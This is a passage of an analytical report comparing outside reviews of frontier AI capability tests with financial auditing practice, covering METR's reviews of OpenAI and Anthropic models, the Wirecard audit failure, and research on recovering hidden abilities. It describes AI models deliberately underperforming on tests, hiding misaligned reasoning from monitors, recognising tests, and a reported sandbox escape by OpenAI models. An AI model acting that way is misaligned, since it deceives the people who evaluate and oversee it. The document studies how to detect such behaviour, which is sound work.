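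| | gpt-oss review |
|---|---|
| Inspected | Draft method, description of the training data, o4-mini transcripts; later the published paper |
| Rerun | None of OpenAI's experiments, in METR's account |
| Independently elicited | SecureBio ran its own biology tests and probed the model by hand, but used the version OpenAI had trained |
| Taken on trust | That OpenAI trained gpt-oss as described, that the published scores are accurate, and that the thresholds are sensible |

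SecureBio found that the trained model did better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, but was less reliable than o3. This was an outside measurement, but it could not show whether a different training method would have produced a more dangerous model.

Much of METR's work was advice to the developer, which the IAASB would class as consulting. As evidence, it could support limited assurance on a narrow claim, such as that METR knew of no urgent flaw that OpenAI had ignored in the published elicitation method. It could not support a conclusion at either level of assurance that gpt-oss is below High, because the criteria were secret. Because the weights are public, a well-funded outside team can still try to beat OpenAI's scores, an advantage outsiders lack with closed models.

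### The GPT-5 assurance checklist

METR ran its own tests of GPT-5 before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR could not tell from these tests whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that hid its abilities, or knew a much better way to run it. So it gave OpenAI an *assurance checklist*, a list of factual statements to confirm or deny. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

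METR did not publish the exact wording of that checklist, according to Lucas Sato, who works there. It did publish the similar one that it sent to Anthropic later that year, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That checklist asked the company to confirm, among other things, that:

- it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability;
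- METR had enough access and information to match the best performance seen inside the company;
- it had told METR about any tools or settings needed to bring out particular abilities;
- it had never observed the model deliberately underperforming, at any stage of training;
- it had held back nothing that researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model could be.

An auditor would recognise most of these as assertions of completeness. The second is especially useful when a score is low, because the developer's staff may already know that a different harness works better.

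When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it published a summary of OpenAI's answers. METR said it had assumed the answers were true and had not independently verified them. It did have other evidence on some of the same points.

| OpenAI's statement | Other evidence METR had |
|---|---|
| It had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | METR tried two other harnesses, including OpenAI's own, and both seemed to do worse than METR's |
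| It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities | The result fitted the trend from earlier models |
| It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning (reasoning towards goals its developer did not intend) | METR found no sign of sandbagging in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning |
| It knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's main results | Other benchmark scores pointed the same way, but OpenAI supplied them |

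The evidence from the transcripts is weaker than it looks. An AI monitor searched 51 of them for sandbagging, and METR staff dismissed its seven alarms as false. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If 5% of the model's runs contained such reasoning and the 51 were a random sample, the chance of catching none would be about

(1 − 0.05 × 0.79)⁵¹ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. A model that sandbagged without writing down its reasons would escape this check altogether. METR itself called its evidence against sandbagging weak.

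### The checklist compared with written representations

Under ISA 580, the international standard on written representations, management must confirm in a letter that it has met its responsibilities for the accounts and handed over all relevant information. The letter must be dated as close as practicable to the date of the auditor's report, but not after it. Even if the letter is reliable, the auditor must still do all the other required work. If management refuses to confirm these basic points, or the auditor seriously doubts management's integrity, the auditor must disclaim an opinion.

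METR's checklist has a similar purpose, and its questions are well chosen. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, which goes beyond what ISA 580 requires. An engineer who knew that an answer was wrong could then object.

The main difference from a financial audit is that METR's conclusion depended more on OpenAI's answers. METR could check OpenAI's statement about elicitation by trying other harnesses, but it had little direct evidence about how OpenAI had trained the model. An auditor aiming for reasonable assurance would look for that evidence, for example in training records or private interviews with the engineers. If OpenAI refused to provide it, that would be a scope limitation.

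Before signing a report, an auditor would also want OpenAI to confirm its answers again, because new information can turn up quickly. For Codex-Max, OpenAI answered the most critical questions on November 10. On November 12, it warned METR that a bug might have affected the version under test, and METR shared its draft report on November 14.

| | GPT-5 evaluation |
|---|---|
| Inspected | The model's written reasoning, with help from an AI monitor |
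| Rerun | None of OpenAI's own tests, in METR's summary |
| Independently elicited | METR's own tasks |
| Taken on trust | OpenAI's answers about training, elicitation and undisclosed information |

This evidence would support limited assurance that METR's estimate was not seriously misleading, as long as the report stated that the conclusion depended on OpenAI's answers. METR's own tests provide better evidence about capability than the gpt-oss review did, but they would not support reasonable assurance of an upper limit, because METR could not corroborate what OpenAI told it about training.

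During the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI again gave METR written answers on key claims. It also gave METR a version of the model without its usual guardrails, so refusals are less likely to have lowered the score.

### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant hidden flaws in code or corrupt its successors' training data.

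The argument depends partly on Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. It would be weaker if better elicitation could make the model much more reliable.

METR began its review on August 20, and the final version of the review covered a draft of the report from October 26. METR read the full report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It also received answers to its checklist and asked for more detail on five subjects.

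One of those follow-up questions exposed an error. Anthropic had first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model trained to make its reasoning look good may learn to leave out the real reasons for its actions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests dishonesty, but METR would have relied on the wrong answer if it had not asked again.

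METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is useful as a trial of the method but provides little assurance about a whole company.

METR's main objections were about the model's goals. It thought Opus 4 could reason about misaligned goals without writing the reasoning down, and that Anthropic had been too confident that its tests would work on a model that recognised it was being tested. It also wanted a better explanation of how hard some kinds of sabotage would be. METR rated these objections significant but not serious enough to change the conclusion. Its final review had three significant objections and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft,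 partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

One of the minor objections concerned elicitation. METR thought that a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might let Opus 4 reliably complete software tasks lasting an hour. It did not build one. METR argued that such a harness would be impractical for sabotage, and that sabotage would require far more ability than reliably completing hour-long tasks. This is similar to a materiality judgement, because METR accepted that the claim might understate the model's ability but did not expect the error to change the overall conclusion.

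### How METR reviewed the redactions

Companies can reasonably keep some technical details secret, but outsiders then can't tell whether the missing passages would change their minds. METR compared the full report with the public version and considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were justified, whether the cuts balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether any removed passage was material to METR's disagreements.

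METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could trust that nothing else was missing. It considered one group of redactions material to its assessment. These covered differences between models, including estimates of how much more computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. METR agreed that the details should stay private but asked for a public summary, which Anthropic added. METR could not directly verify the estimates.

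This check is valuable and would be easy to repeat at other companies. An accountant could probably give reasonable assurance that the public version matches the full one except where marked, because they could compare the two documents line by line. That opinion would not cover whether the full version is correct.

### The 2026 reviews

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed two drafts of it. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended that readers use the review of the February draft, because it assessed the report as METR first received it. In a financial audit, management usually corrects mistakes before publishing the accounts, whereas METR's two reviews let readers see what had changed between drafts.

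METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with stronger reservations than in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains two major objections to the February draft. The first is that Opus 4.6 might behave well because it recognised Anthropic's tests as artificial. The second is that those tests had missed misaligned behaviour.

The second objection was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities. The main evidence was a small survey of its employees, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. Anthropic had also made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks, and had not used further training to find out how well the model could hide its reasoning. An assessor would make the same complaint if the hypothetical developer had supported its 6% score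 by asking its staff whether the model seemed dangerous.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers affected METR's assessment. An automated search for training exercises that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the exercises. Anthropic staff had looked at those exercises manually and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which substantially reduced METR's concern. An auditor would want to repeat some of that manual check, since the exercises on which a search fails may differ from the others.

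In another case, Anthropic privately told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems, and that the true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Financial auditors reason similarly when one mistake leads them to doubt the process behind other figures.

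The February draft had five redactions. METR thought all five were reasonable, but that one label should also have mentioned operational security and that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have disclosed the other information it shared with METR privately.

Anthropic's revisions had a modest effect. METR had objected that Anthropic's reasons for not expecting dangerous goals dealt mainly with one stage of training, although other stages could also produce such goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for the March draft drops this objection and raises its rating of the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree". Both major objections remained, as did METR's "uncertain" rating for the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's overall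 conclusion did not change, and was nearly the same as in the 2025 pilot.

| | 2025 pilot report | 2026 report on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected | Full report, internal review, sample test data, evidence about an autonomy threshold, one employee interview | Full report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Rerun | None of Anthropic's tests, in the evidence METR lists | None of Anthropic's tests, in the evidence METR lists |
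| Independently elicited | Earlier time-horizon measurements that METR had not made for the review | Time-horizon measurements and preliminary results from unreleased METR tests |
| Taken on trust | Most checklist answers and the computing estimates | Much of what Anthropic said privately about training and its own checks |

The 2025 evidence would support limited assurance, since METR read widely and asked good questions but reran none of Anthropic's tests. For 2026, an accountant would probably give a qualified limited-assurance conclusion, with exceptions for the upper limit on capabilities and the claim about hidden goals. METR wrote "we agree" in both cases, which sounds more like the positive opinion in a reasonable assurance report. Its ratings of individual claims are more informative than its overall agreement because they show how weak METR considered some of the support.

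METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Financial auditors similarly use events after the year-end to test estimates. But an assessor who has to advise on a model before its release does not have this kind of evidence.

In May, METR reviewed another Anthropic document, the section on automated research in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, and recommended the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also used evidence from its work on the sabotage report.

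These reviews were still voluntary. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR has gained some independence over what it publishes. The companies that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the text, although METR says it did not design the project to provide robust accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators closer access in September 2026.

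## Experiments in which a properly run test understated a model's ability

METR's reviews relied on the developers' word that they knew of no hidden abilities and no way of running the model that would give much better results. Nobody could fully check this, because nobody knew the models' true abilities. Other researchers have avoided this problem by starting with a model whose ability they already know, hiding part of that ability, and measuring how much of it a tester recovers. Their experiments bear on the most serious objection to auditing capability tests, which is that staff can follow every procedure and still report a score far below the model's true ability.

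### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password. Because they could test the models with the password, they knew how much ability there was to recover. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

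An auditor who inspected only the test of a locked model would find nothing wrong, because the questions are suitable, the scoring is correct, the logs are complete, and the score is low on every run.

The best way to recover the ability was *fine-tuning*, or further training, on good worked answers. On tasks that call for a long answer, a single worked answer often restored most of the lost performance, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked other kinds too, even when each had its own password. The quality of the answers mattered more than the quantity. Training on answers from a weaker model that made many mistakes left performance below the known level, however many answers were used.

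Sometimes a tester has no correct answers to show the model but can recognise one. The tester can then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model's successful attempts. This often worked, but less reliably than training on correct examples, because a model that almost never succeeds leaves few attempts to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed on their most strongly locked models, while training on correct examples still recovered the ability. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss also relied on reinforcement learning, so the model's low scores reflect its full ability only if that training worked, although nobody has reported signs that gpt-oss was performing below its ability.

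The need for good worked answers makes dangerous abilities harder to test. If a model's hidden skill at network intrusion exceeds its testers' own, they can't write the examples that would bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues identify this as the case where fine-tuning may be unreliable.

The locks in these experiments may also have been easier to undo than ones that arise naturally. The experiments used small models. For most tasks, the locked model learned its hidden skill by imitating a separate model trained for that task, which may have made the skill easier to bring out. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

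### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew there was something to find, but an outside assessor usually doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set up a blind version of the experiment with researchers from two other organisations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a red team and a team of investigators. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. A model counted as sandbagging only if it scored at least ten percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it. The other three models did not sandbag, though two of them had harmless odd habits meant to mislead the investigators.

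The blue team, of three or four people, received the models and their test scores and had to work out which models were deliberately underperforming. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, rewrite prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's belief that it was sandbagging, before training | After training |
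|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated its percentages, because an accusation counted as correct only if the percentage was at least 90%. Even so, the team's first report wrongly named Cedar as the only model that should be deployed. Yew, the model it suspected most, wasn't hiding any ability. It was a copy, padded to look larger, of the small, honest model the team had as a trusted reference.

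Much of the trouble came from prompting. The team tried many prompts and looked for suspicious jumps in performance, but honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones. Transcripts of Cedar's work showed nothing odd. The team also used *probes*, simple detectors trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless patterns of wording in other models, and the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

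Training worked far better. After training on one correct worked example, Cedar performed at least as well as it did with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test and lowered its suspicion of Oak, which changed its answer from right to wrong. When the researchers trained Oak after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

How much hidden ability the training recovered depended heavily on its content. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered none from either sandbagging model. A developer that removed refusals before its 200 network runs, as in the earlier example, would have passed its refusal check and still missed an ability hidden in this way. Training on a different test helped with Cedar, which underperformed across many kinds of task, but would not have exposed Oak, which underperformed on only one.

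Honest models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team wrongly continued to suspect it. Such gains are a serious problem for anyone who wants to accuse a developer of cheating, but a smaller one for an assessor who wants to know whether a model is below a safety threshold. If one worked example raises the model above that threshold, anyone who can train the model can do the same, and the reason for the earlier low score hardly affects the risk.

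The assessor has to check that the gain is a real ability. In the game's tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always played the same way, so a trained model could win by repeating the moves in its example. Most models scored close to 100% after training, but this was little evidence of real ability. Oak's gain of about 35 points was also much larger than the 13 points its password unlocked, so the training had probably taught it something new.

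The game was too small to give reliable error rates, with one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial round. The red team also trained its models to underperform, so they resemble a dishonest developer's models more than ones that underperform by accident after ordinary training. But the rules kept the blue team from learning how the models were trained. A real auditor would ask for the training records, which in this case would have exposed the locks.

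### Methods that alter a model's internal activity

Some newer methods leave the model's weights alone and change its internal activity while it answers. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tested this on three small open-weight models with four types of lock. They measured success as the share of the hidden performance that came back:

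R = (score after the intervention − locked score) / (honest score − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 80% when honest, and an intervention raises its locked score to 74%, R is 54/60, or 0.9.

A language model processes text in layers, each passing its results to the next. Tan and colleagues compared each model's internal activity in its honest and locked states, and found a single direction along which the two differed. They then reset the activity along that direction to its honest value at one layer. For three types of lock, this recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median R of 96%. For the fourth type, it failed at every layer, but a second intervention, which replays the internal traces left by the password, restored the full ability.

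*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* takes a related approach.

In that 2026 paper, the researchers switched off the attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) whose connections had changed most in a sandbagging model. This improved the model's performance when it was sandbagging and barely changed its performance when it was answering honestly.

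These methods could eventually give auditors evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, but so far Tan and colleagues have needed information that an outsider would rarely have. Their first method requires examples of the model answering in both its honest and locked states. Their second starts from a recorded password, although the exact wording mattered surprisingly little. An auditor who had the real password could type it in instead of using the method. Tan and colleagues also used multiple-choice science questions, which are much simpler than breaking into a network.

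### Whether models hold back without being taught to

In all of these experiments, people taught or told the models to underperform. A model that underperformed for its own reasons would normally first have to notice that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run, though this may not hold for other models. Researchers usually look for such signs in a model's written reasoning, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it there. Noticing a test also doesn't mean that a model will deliberately do badly on it.

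In a later Apollo evaluation, GPT-5.5 apparently recognised many of the tests but still did its best. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove the ability being tested. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. The model still answered every question correctly on two versions of one test and scored 99.6% on another.

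People in the field disagree about how worrying this is. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who warns that evaluators are losing the ability to test models while the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. The GPT-5.5 result fits Mallen's view, but it would not reassure an assessor about a future model that had also learned to hide its awareness. For now, weak testing probably causes low scores more often than deliberate underperformance does.

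### Outsiders who beat a developer's score

Weak testing has produced some large errors outside experiments. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post from a site that tracks AI companies' safety work, compares two sets of results on part of RE-Bench, a group of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model, but METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic's own test gave its newer model, Sonnet 3.7, a score of 0.24. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

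Anthropic says its scores are not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the 0.30 gap may come from differences in the test rather than missed ability. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's report had no way to know that another tester had obtained a much higher figure.

Meta's discrepancy was larger. When other researchers repeated some of its hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The post concludes that the model still lacked dangerous hacking abilities. The error may therefore not have changed the decision about safeguards, which is the test for decision-based materiality, but Meta's results were not sound evidence for that decision.

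An outsider can catch some understatements by reading a test's documentation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A process inspector who read the scoring rule could have asked why it allowed only one attempt when real users can try again.

Auditors can also inspect how performance changes with cost. When UK AISI raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if it is still improving, and calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. An auditor unsure whether $50 per run was enough could at least ask the developer for results at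 $25, $50 and $100.

If the score is still rising at $100, the test is clearly inadequate to support a claim that the model lacks the ability. A flat curve is much weaker evidence that the test is adequate. It shows that spending more on this method doesn't raise the score, but a password-locked model would probably produce a flat curve too.

### Understated ability as an unrecorded debt

Auditors look for debts that a company has left out of its books by checking payments made after the financial year ends. Suppose a furniture maker's year ends on December 31, and in January its auditor finds a $40,000 payment to a timber supplier. The delivery note shows that the timber arrived on December 20, so the company already owed the money at the end of the year. If the December accounts leave out the debt, they understate what the company owed by $40,000.

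The auditor can also write to suppliers and ask what the company owes them. It makes sense to include regular suppliers whose recorded balance is zero, because the company's records would not show an omitted debt. Both procedures work because someone outside the company wants to be paid and keeps a record.

Like an unrecorded debt, a hidden ability leaves the developer's report incomplete, but there is no creditor who can confirm it to an auditor. The three kinds of outside work differ in how well they can make up for the lack of such a source.

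Process inspection can reveal a weak written plan, such as DeepMind's single attempt, or training records showing that someone suppressed the ability. It is unlikely to reveal a problem when the plan looks reasonable and nobody knows of a better one. Reperformance is worse in this respect, because repeating the test on a locked model produces the same low score, and the agreement may make everyone more confident in that score.

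Independent elicitation is the only one of the three that can measure how much ability the developer missed. METR got 0.51 where Anthropic got 0.21, and the difference measures what Anthropic missed, as far as the two figures are comparable. But an outsider who finds no further ability can't conclude that there is none. One team spent 160 person-hours looking for this kind of deception and failed to detect it in Cedar. Tan and colleagues' first method recovered nearly all of the locked ability in most runs with three types of lock, but failed on the fourth type.

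Mahran (2026) argues more generally, in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, that a strong model may be able to answer as a weaker one would if it knows what its evaluator can notice. Tests can expose a weaker model that tries to seem stronger, because it can't give different answers to two questions that look the same to it. But Mahran proves that no evaluator who observes only behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. A developer that relies on behaviour alone to show that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating.

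The proof has limited practical reach because it concerns a model's ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task, and because real imitations are rarely exact. It is also consistent with the success of fine-tuning. In Mahran's account, training changes the weights and so produces a different model, which may no longer imitate the weaker one. This may help explain why training on one worked example achieved more in the auditing game than all the prompts.

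The nearest equivalent to the January payment is what users discover about a model after its release. An auditor could compare a developer's pre-release scores for its last few models with the best scores anyone later got from them. If the developer's scores were ten points too low every time, the auditor should expect a similar error in the latest score. The comparison would be less informative about a new model that differed greatly from the old ones. It would also miss abilities that users kept secret, including those of most interest to criminals.

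### Planting known abilities

An auditor could test a developer's evaluation team by giving it a model with hidden abilities, much as airport managers test security staff by sending dummy weapons through the scanners. In the hypothetical intrusion test, suppose the auditor takes an older model that completes 30% of the exercises and locks it so that it completes only 6%. The developer's team, which doesn't know about the lock, runs its usual process and reports that the model completes 24%. By Tan and colleagues' measure, the process recovered (24 − 6)/(30 − 6), or 75%, of the hidden performance.

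Greenblatt and colleagues proposed password-locked models as a way to test elicitation methods. An auditor could extend this directly by testing how much of a locked model's hidden ability the developer's team can recover. This would measure the developer's process, whereas inspection gives only an impression of it. It would also make the vague promise of "rigorous" elicitation easier to check, since a team that recovered almost nothing would clearly not be keeping that promise, however much time it had spent.

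Auditors could apply the same check to themselves. The earlier risk calculation assumed that an independent team would miss under-elicitation one time in five, which was a guess. In the second phase of the auditing game, the blue team recovered Cedar's ability and missed Oak's. One miss in two attempts is consistent with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 1% to 99%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 20%, a team would have to recover 14 planted abilities out of 14, since

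0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

At the game's pace of 48 person-hours per model, this would take one person about 17 weeks, not counting the time needed to make the models. To show a rate below 10%, the team would need 29 successes in a row. A national testing institute could manage this every year or two, but a small firm probably couldn't.

A harder problem is that planted abilities may not resemble the ones developers miss. If an auditor had checked Tan and colleagues' first method on only the three types of lock where it usually worked, the auditor would have recorded a success rate of 85% and had no warning that the method would fail on the fourth. Naturally hidden abilities may differ even more from planted ones. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of their own goals or reasoning.

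A lock also tests for only one kind of failure. A team that is good at undoing locks may still be bad at building tools for a long hacking task, and the model's score would then be too low. To test for this, the auditor could choose a model from which an outsider has already obtained a high score, using a method unknown to the developer. The developer's team would then test the model in its usual way, and the auditor would compare the two scores. For example, Anthropic's score of 0.21 would be 41% of the known performance, METR's 0.51, if the two scores were fully comparable.

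The auditor should not use this result to correct a reported score, for example by dividing the reported 6% by 0.75 to get 8%. A process that recovers 75% of planted abilities might recover all or none of the ability hidden in the next model. A bad result is still a good reason to reject the developer's process, but some doubt remains even after a good one.

### Tests that are too costly or dangerous to repeat

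A developer might accept all this but reply that outsiders can't repeat some tests, let alone improve on them. OpenAI gave cost and expertise as its reasons for not asking reviewers to repeat the gpt-oss training. Time is also a problem. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, narrowed its work, and ended up with four. AEF-1, the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

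The cost argument is strongest for large training runs. It is weaker for a first check, because the most effective method in the auditing game needed only one worked example. Writing that example could still take an expert weeks for a long intrusion, and an assessor might not be allowed to write one for work on biological weapons. But many tests fall between these extremes, and if a developer claims a test is too expensive to improve, an assessor could ask which cheaper attempts the developer would permit.

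Tan and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the closed environment of an internal hacking test and got into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 3, UK AISI told OpenAI about an incident in one of its own routine hacking tests. OpenAI has since said that it will review its approach to third-party testing, including requests to lower a model's safeguards or connect it to the internet. An outside tester would often need those permissions to beat the developer's score.

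Danger is a good reason to control where and how an outsider runs a test, but it does not make an unchecked low score more accurate. If nobody outside the company can safely make a stronger attempt, the auditor has a scope limitation and can conclude less about the model's ability. The auditor should also ask how the developer ran its own test safely, because an outside team could then work in the same facility with the same isolation and monitoring.

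As another compromise, the auditor could choose the method and watch the developer's staff carry it out, much as accountants attend a client's stocktake and pick some of the shelves to count. For example, the auditor could supply a worked answer new to the staff, have them train the model on it, and watch them rerun the test on fresh exercises. This would reveal more than repeating the original test, at less risk than handing over a model without safeguards. It would still depend on the staff trying hard to raise a score that their employer would prefer to keep low.

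## Wirecard and the Gujarat pollution audits: skepticism and who pays the auditor

Staff who test a model for dangerous abilities may have a reason to stop at a low score, much as managers have a reason to report a high profit. An auditor has to rely partly on these people for evidence, and their company often pays the auditor's fee. Audit standards address the first problem by setting out when auditors should be suspicious and how they should respond. The conflict of interest created by the fee has been harder to address, and some of the best evidence on it comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

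### How auditors put skepticism into practice

ISA 200 defines *professional skepticism* as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of evidence. Auditors don't have to assume that managers are lying, and may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. But they can't accept weak evidence just because they believe the managers are honest.

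Two other standards require specific work based on this attitude. ISA 240, on fraud, requires the audit team to discuss how and where management could falsify the accounts. The team must presume a risk of fraud in reported revenue unless it can justify a different view. It must also include some procedures that the client can't predict, such as counting the stock at a warehouse without notice.

ISA 505 covers *external confirmation*, a reply that a third party sends directly to the auditor. To confirm a bank balance, the auditor writes and sends the request and receives the bank's reply, so the client has no chance to alter it. If the reply looks doubtful, the auditor must look for more evidence. If management refuses to let the auditor send a request, the auditor must find out why, and an unreasonable refusal can lead to a scope limitation.

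### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. The accounting firm EY approved its accounts for about a decade. According to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on June 22, 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. Wirecard filed for insolvency that week. The insolvency administrator has still found no trace of the money, which finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) puts at €1.7 billion.

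Wirecard said partner companies processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence. A trustee in Singapore supposedly held large sums from this business at OCBC, a local bank. Between 2016 and 2018, EY did not ask OCBC about the money, according to *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, a Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

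OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020), so asking the bank directly would probably have exposed the problem. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws, but if those laws prevented a reply, EY still needed to find other reliable evidence or qualify its opinion.

EY had an earlier warning in March 2016, when a director of the trustee almost revealed the truth about the accounts, according to The Irish Times (2023). After Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain his statement, he confirmed to EY that he held the cash. A skeptical auditor would then have checked with the bank, because the trustee's word was in doubt.

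Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, in October 2019 to investigate allegations in the press. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) found that about €1 billion in payments into the escrow accounts were supported only by the trustee's confirmations. KPMG matched another €85 million to bank statements, but those came from Wirecard's own bank. KPMG could not determine whether the revenue from the partner companies existed.

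KPMG also saw letters in which two banks named Wirecard companies as the owners of escrow funds. It rightly declined to rely on the letters until the responsible department at each bank had confirmed them directly. Wirecard was by then claiming that the money had moved to the Philippines, and in June 2020 the banks there told EY that the account documents it had seen were "spurious".

EY had meanwhile asked Wirecard to prove that the accounts existed by transferring €440 million in four instalments, according to The National. Wirecard kept postponing the payments. Wirecard could not have passed this test with forged letters, and EY would have learned much more by running it in 2016.

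EY says Wirecard ran an elaborate international fraud that even the most robust audit might have missed. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that EY failed to spot forged bank letters, but a weaker one for the OCBC accounts, because EY had not tried a routine procedure.

Martin Wambach, a special investigator for the German parliament, found that EY's audits of Wirecard missed signs of fraud and relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. One sign was that the partner business had a high and rising profit margin even though it added less value than Wirecard's main business, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*.

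Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000, and barred the firm from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years. The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) cites people with direct knowledge of the investigation, who said the regulator considered the audits at least negligent, and in some cases grossly negligent, but did not establish criminal intent. EY disputed some of the findings but dropped its appeal.

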